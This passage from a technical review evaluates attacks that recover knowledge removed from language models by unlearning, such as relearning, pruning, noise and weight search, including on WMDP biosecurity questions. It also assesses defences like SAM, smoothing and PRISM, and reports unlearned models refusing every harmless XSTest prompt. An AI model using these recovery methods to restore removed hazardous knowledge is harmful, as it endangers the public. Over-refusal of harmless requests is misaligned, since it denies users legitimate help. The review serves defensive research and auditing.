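The paper reports that the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. This discrepancy does not affect its most striking result, in which a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. There was no retrained model for comparison, so some of the gain could be new learning. Tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, which suggests that it taught little, but this is weak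 evidence because the original model had already learned the material.

Che and colleagues studied pruning much less, testing only 15% sparsity, so there is no dose-response curve. In the TOFU experiments, the largest recoveries came at higher sparsities. The pruning attack took 224 forward passes and no training, while GCG, one of the gradient-guided prompt searches, took between 5,120 and 25,600. According to the paper's general description, attacks without fine-tuning used 64 WMDP biology questions that were not part of the evaluation. If these served as Wanda's calibration text, the mask may have favoured weights that matter for biology questions, although the model could not have learned the answers to the evaluation questions from them.

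Across the 65 models, the gain from pruning correlated with the gain from prompt attacks. It also correlated, more weakly, with the success of a private UK AI Security Institute attack that most of the team had never seen. In a cluster analysis, fine-tuning on Wikipedia and pruning behaved like gradient-free prompt attacks, while fine-tuning on biology text behaved differently.

Eight checkpoints from one training run are not independent, as the paper acknowledges, so its p-values are only a rough guide. Early checkpoints might also create a correlation by themselves, because a model that has forgotten little has little for any attack to recover. Che and colleagues weighted the models by how well they had unlearned, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. A cleaner check would compare models that had forgotten the same amount.

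Pruning therefore looks like a low-compute way to screen for vulnerability to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning is better for a cautious upper estimate of how well those attacks can do. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's private attack on 60.

### Random and searched perturbations

Between random noise and unrestricted fine-tuning lies a search for the most effective weight change of limited size. Zhang, Xia and colleagues, whose 2026 systematisation paper also supplied the guarantee for noise, ran this attack on unlearned models. It looks for a change v that lowers the loss on some of the forgotten data. After each training step, if v has grown longer than a radius η, the attack shrinks it back:

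v ← η · v / ‖v‖

The attack changes the weights only slightly, but the change comes from training on data, so it is not a perturbation in the sense used for noise and pruning. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, the attack used 500 images, 10% of the forgotten class's training set. The model may have relearned the class from those images, so the information argument does not apply.

The search is also far more efficient than noise, because it can spend its whole length on the direction that helps most.

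Recovery rose with the radius, partly because every change allowed at η = 0.4 is also allowed at η = 0.8, so a perfect search could never do worse with the larger radius. It is therefore more useful to compare each unlearned model with the retrained model at the same radius, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues included. After unlearning by gradient ascent, or by influence functions (which estimate how the weights would differ without the forgotten data), the attack restored accuracy on the forgotten class nearly to its level before unlearning. Models unlearned by further training on the retained data stayed near the retrained model at η = 0.4 and fell below it at η = 0.8.

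Nearly all of this evidence concerns images. In the only text experiment, Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on sentiment and toxicity tasks, using text altered to be hard to learn from, and unlearning was then attempted on three of the tasks. Accuracy rose on two of them. Only the first task looked forgotten, and modest changes found by search restored it. Even on that task, one unlearning method had lowered accuracy only from 78.8% to 75.6%, while retraining gave 69.3%. Classifying the tone of a sentence is also a general skill, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model can recover a name or a date.

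### Common misreadings

Most mistakes in reading these curves come from leaving out one comparison.

| Result | Tempting conclusion | Control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or pruning recovers nothing | The information is gone | Train on some forgotten facts and test others, with the retrained model alongside |
| Nothing changes at any dose | The forgetting is robust | Raise the dose until utility falls, and check that the model worked to begin with |
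| Answers return at a small α | The unlearned weights still held them | Move the retrained model toward the original by the same fraction |
| The best of many seeds recovers answers | Noise reliably undoes the forgetting | Report the mean, and score the chosen seed on questions not used to choose it |
| Accuracy rises to 25% on four-option questions | Knowledge is returning | Measure recovery from the chance level |
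| Answer probability rises | The model can state the facts again | Score only the tokens that name the fact, and read freely written answers |
| Forget score and utility rise together | The disturbance uncovered hidden facts | Disturb the retrained model, and test neighbouring topics |
| Recovery peaks, then falls | Higher doses restore the forgetting | Apply the same doses to the original model |
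| Recovery grows with the search radius | More hidden knowledge lies further out | Run the same search on the retrained model |

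## Training for forgetting that survives perturbation

During unlearning, a developer can search for weight changes that would undo it, before any auditor does. Ordinary unlearning requires only that the final model fail to answer questions about Carmen Montenegro, while robust unlearning also requires this of every model with weights close to the final ones. The best-known method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which researchers developed to help models generalise to new data. Fan, Jia and colleagues adapted it to unlearning in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*.

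### One step of sharpness-aware unlearning

Let F be the forget objective, the quantity that unlearning tries to make small. For GradDiff, F is −L_forget, so a low F means a high loss on the forgotten answers. Ordinary unlearning minimises F(θ) + λR(θ), where R is the loss on the retain set and λ sets its weight. SAM replaces F(θ) with its worst value nearby:

minimise over θ: max F(θ + δ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, plus λR(θ)

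Here δ is a change to the weights and ρ is the largest length it may have. Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM treats F as a straight slope, F(θ + δ) ≈ F(θ) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of F. The change that raises this most points along g:

δ* = ρ · g / ‖g‖

One training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute g on some forget-set examples.
2. Scale it to length ρ and add it to the weights, which gives the worst nearby model.
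3. Compute the forget gradient again at those shifted weights.
4. Return to the unshifted weights and compute the retain gradient there.
5. Update the unshifted weights using the gradients from steps 3 and 4.

If a model had two weights, with g = (3, −4) and ρ = 0.01, step 2 would add (0.006, −0.008). Computing a second forget gradient makes each step slower. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) measured 11.1 seconds per step for NPO with SAM and 6.5 for plain NPO.

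Step 2 is a small relearning attack. With NPO and a single example, δ* points in the same direction that ordinary training on the forgotten answer would move the weights. Plain NPO makes weaker updates once the answer is improbable, but with SAM the strong updates continue for as long as a short step would make the answer probable again.

Putting δ* into the slope approximation gives F(θ) + ρ‖g‖, so SAM in effect penalises a steep forget objective. It aims for a guarantee over a very small region. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01, while the unlearning update in the earlier 8-billion-weight example had a length of 2.2. The first relearning step with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.00001, would move that model by about 0.9, or ninety times ρ. Protection against real attacks therefore has to extend well beyond the region used in training, and only experiments can show whether it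 does.

Rounding can also erase such a small perturbation. A change of length 0.01 spread evenly over 8 billion weights alters each weight by about 0.0000001, so developers should apply δ in 32-bit precision.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces the worst nearby model with an average over random ones:

F_smooth(θ) = average of F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) · tr(H_F)

H_F is the Hessian of F, and the approximation is the curvature formula derived earlier for the noise test. For GradDiff, H_F is the negative of the forget loss's Hessian, so minimising F_smooth steers the model away from peaks of the forget loss, where noise tends to bring answers back.

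Of the training methods discussed here, smoothing most closely matches a Gaussian noise test. It controls the total curvature, whereas SAM controls the slope in one direction. But smoothing targets the average noise draw, so an occasional draw could still recover an answer. Fan and colleagues averaged three draws per training step. They give a search range of 0.001 to 0.1 for the perturbation strength but not the σ used for their results, so an auditor cannot tell which noise levels the training covered.

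Lang, Zhang and colleagues reached the same objective by another route in *Downgrade to Upgrade*. They used zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the gradient by comparing the objective at two randomly chosen points on opposite sides of the current weights:

[F(θ + μu) − F(θ − μu)] / (2μ) · u

Here u is a random direction and μ a small distance. On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed objective. On MUSE's Harry Potter text, the resulting models resisted 4-bit rounding and 100 steps of relearning better than models trained with Adam. However, they had forgotten less to begin with and had the lowest utility. A hybrid that alternated blocks of Adam steps with blocks of zeroth-order steps largely avoided these drawbacks, and it outperformed SAM on both tests.

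### How much SAM helps against relearning

Fan and colleagues unlearned Zephyr on WMDP, then trained the unlearned models on a few forget-set examples. The table shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions, averaged over five random choices of examples. The original model scores 64%.

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
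| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO + smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff + SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU + SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

SAM delayed recovery but did not prevent it. After one pass over 60 examples, the NPO model had regained nearly everything it had unlearned, and the version with SAM had regained about three quarters.

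The original Zephyr scores 58% on MMLU, so a utility floor set at 80% of that score would be 46.5%. Every NPO and GradDiff model in the table falls below it. Most of that loss came from the unlearning methods, since adding SAM to NPO lowered its score by only two more points. The RMU models kept their utility, but SAM lowered their accuracy after relearning by only three to five points. The models that gained most from SAM were therefore ones a deployer would probably reject for their low utility.

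RMU's weakness may be partly due to which layers were perturbed during training. RMU updates only layers 5 to 7, but relearning can change every layer in the model. When Fan and colleagues perturbed layers 1 to 7 instead of only the updated layers, the model resisted relearning better.

A larger ρ makes unlearning more robust but reduces utility. On the Harry Potter text, the score for reciting forgotten passages after relearning was 68 with plain NPO, 71 with SAM at ρ = 0.001, 58 at 0.01 and 53 at 0.1. Fan and colleagues write that the largest radius stops the model from forgetting effectively, but their figures show a forget score of zero before relearning at every radius. The largest radius instead reduced knowledge of the retain set, which scored 24, compared with 35 for plain NPO and 67 for the original model.

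### PRISM: smoothing activations as well as weights

Yan and colleagues' method, PRISM, adds protection against adversarial prompts, which change a model's activations but not its weights. They first train a probe to tell forget-set activations from harmless ones at a chosen layer. Its training data include activations shifted slightly in the direction that most increases its error, so small shifts should not cause it to misclassify them. They then train the model to unlearn the forget set until the probe classes the model's activations on that set as harmless, using SAM to make the result hold for nearby weights.

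PRISM also removes the part of the forget gradient g_f that lies along the retain gradient g_r:

g_f − (g_f·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

A small enough step along what remains after the projection leaves the retain loss unchanged. Without the projection, the retain-set knowledge score after 50 relearning steps was 1, compared with 47 for the full method.

The table gives scores on the Harry Potter benchmark before relearning and after 50 and 100 steps of relearning. The NPO results are for NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set.

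| Method | Retain-set knowledge | Reciting forgotten text | Answering forgotten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 30 / 25 / 57 | 0 / 3.5 / 17.6 | 0 / 0 / 33.8 |
| NPO + SAM | 33 / 9 / 61 | 0 / 3.5 / 15.6 | 0 / 0 / 35.4 |
| PRISM | 50 / 47 / 63 | 0 / 0.7 / 6.8 | 0 / 0.3 / 33.0 |

PRISM preserved much more utility than the others and recited less, but after 100 steps it answered about as many forgotten questions as they did. The 50-step result for NPO with SAM is uninformative because the model scores 9 on the retain set and can hardly answer anything.

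A model retrained without the books scores 14 for recitation and 29 for answers on the same benchmark, according to *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026). After 100 steps, even plain NPO scored only a few points higher, so the attack had recovered little for any method to resist. Fan and colleagues' relearning on these books was much stronger, raising NPO's recitation score to 68.

Yan and colleagues also combine forgetting, utility and privacy into one score. On the news articles, PRISM scores 0.52 and NPO with SAM scores 0. The score is a geometric mean, so a zero on any one component makes the total zero. They attribute the result for NPO with SAM to poor privacy, so it does not show that the method failed on all three components.

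PRISM made the model refuse more harmless requests, an effect the retain set does not capture. After unlearning on WMDP, the model refused every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 88% before unlearning. The model trained using NPO with SAM also refused every prompt.

### Stopping once the model has forgotten enough

Some of the lost utility may come from continuing to push after the model has forgotten. Choi and colleagues set a target τ for the forget loss and adjust the strength of forgetting, λ_f, after each step:

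λ_f ← max(0, λ_f + μ(τ − L_forget))

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 4, a loss of 3 raises λ_f by 0.5 and a loss of 5 lowers it by 0.5. If the loss stays above τ, λ_f reaches zero and the model trains only on the retain set. The method measures L_forget at the nearby weights most favourable to recovery, so λ_f falls only when the loss at those weights is above τ.

With every method tuned to about 26% accuracy on the forgotten topics in WMDP, Fan and colleagues' method scored 41% on MMLU, close to the original paper's figure, while SAUL scored 54%. On TOFU, SAM raised a combined score for retained knowledge from 66 to 73 when used with the stopping rule, but lowered it from 61 to 57 without the rule.

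These results concern the drawbacks of smoothing, not how long the forgetting lasts. Choi and colleagues tested paraphrased questions but left stronger recovery attacks to future work. They caution that stability under small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to such attacks.

Researchers disagree about whether the forget loss should be flat. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) use SAM to learn the retain set in one part of the model and increase sharpness to unlearn the forget set in the other part. They reason that overfitting can help when the aim is to forget particular examples. A version of this method kept 53.5% on MMLU in Choi and colleagues' comparison, which did not include relearning either.

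### Random Noise Augmentation solves a different problem

If a user asks which of four writers wrote a famous novel, and Montenegro's name is among the wrong options, the model should still answer correctly. It may fail because unlearning has taught it to behave badly when her name appears. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, with words from the forget set acting as accidental triggers.

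Its remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds small Gaussian noise to the model's activations on retain-set questions during training. The paper models a stray forget-set word as a random shift, with variance η, in the activations. The resulting change in the output has covariance ηJᵀJ, where J describes how strongly the output depends on the activations. Training with noise makes the model less sensitive to such shifts.

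The paper calls this retain-robustness, to distinguish it from forget-robustness, which concerns whether forgotten knowledge comes back. It considers a user who asks innocent questions through an API and cannot change the weights, so a good result doesn't show whether pruning would restore the model's knowledge of Montenegro's genre.

*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the internal representations of forget-set examples so that forgetting extends to similar text. An auditor who reads that a method is "robust to noise" should check whether the noise was added to the weights or the activations, and on which data.

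### Which disturbances researchers have tested

Most papers on robust unlearning test against relearning, quantization or adversarial prompts. *Beyond Sharp Minima* (2025) searches the neighbourhood of the weights during training and reports results on relearning and jailbreaks. Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, optimise against fine-tuning attacks and then test against them. *Forgetting Only What Matters* covers quantization and jailbreaks.

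*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) addresses only quantization. It trains small add-on matrices at a high learning rate to make the update large enough to survive rounding. A larger update might also survive pruning, particularly if it changes the larger weights, but that needs a separate test.

Fan and colleagues came closest to a noise test of smoothed unlearning when they plotted the forget loss as the weights moved along two random Gaussian directions. The forget loss changed sharply around the NPO model and much more gently around the smoothed versions, while the retain loss looked similar for all of them. This is encouraging, but two directions are a small sample, and the plots do not show whether any forgotten answers returned or how a retrained model would respond to the same perturbations.

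Yuan and Yuan's stochastic rounding is still the clearest success against pruning. Sparsity-Aware Unlearning also targets pruning, but it trains the model again afterwards. SAM has no obvious way to stop bfloat16 from confining the unlearning update to the smallest weights. Pruning removes those weights, and the update with them, however flat the forget loss is.

Siddiqui and colleagues interpolated unlearned image classifiers back toward the original model, including classifiers trained to resist relearning. Lang and colleagues interpolated between pairs of unlearned language models, which does not test a return to the original. Full interpolation restores the original model whatever the training method, so training can at most raise α50.

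### Judging a claim of robustness

An auditor can put these questions to any paper or developer that claims robust forgetting:

1. Was the disturbance in the test different from the one in training? SAM trains against small relearning steps, so a relearning test favours it. The large gains from tampering that Che and colleagues found in most of their models are a reason to try several kinds of attack.
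2. How high did the doses go? NPO with SAM looks strong after 20 relearning examples and much weaker after 60.
3. Was the model useful before the test, and did it stay useful at each dose? *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the field judges unlearning jointly on forgetting and utility, and a robustness claim needs the same treatment.
4. Did the compared models start from the same level of forgetting? In Fan and colleagues' experiment, RMU began at 34% accuracy and NPO at 26%, so their scores after relearning are not directly comparable.
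5. How did a retrained model respond to the same disturbance? Without that comparison, a low score may only mean that the attack was weak.
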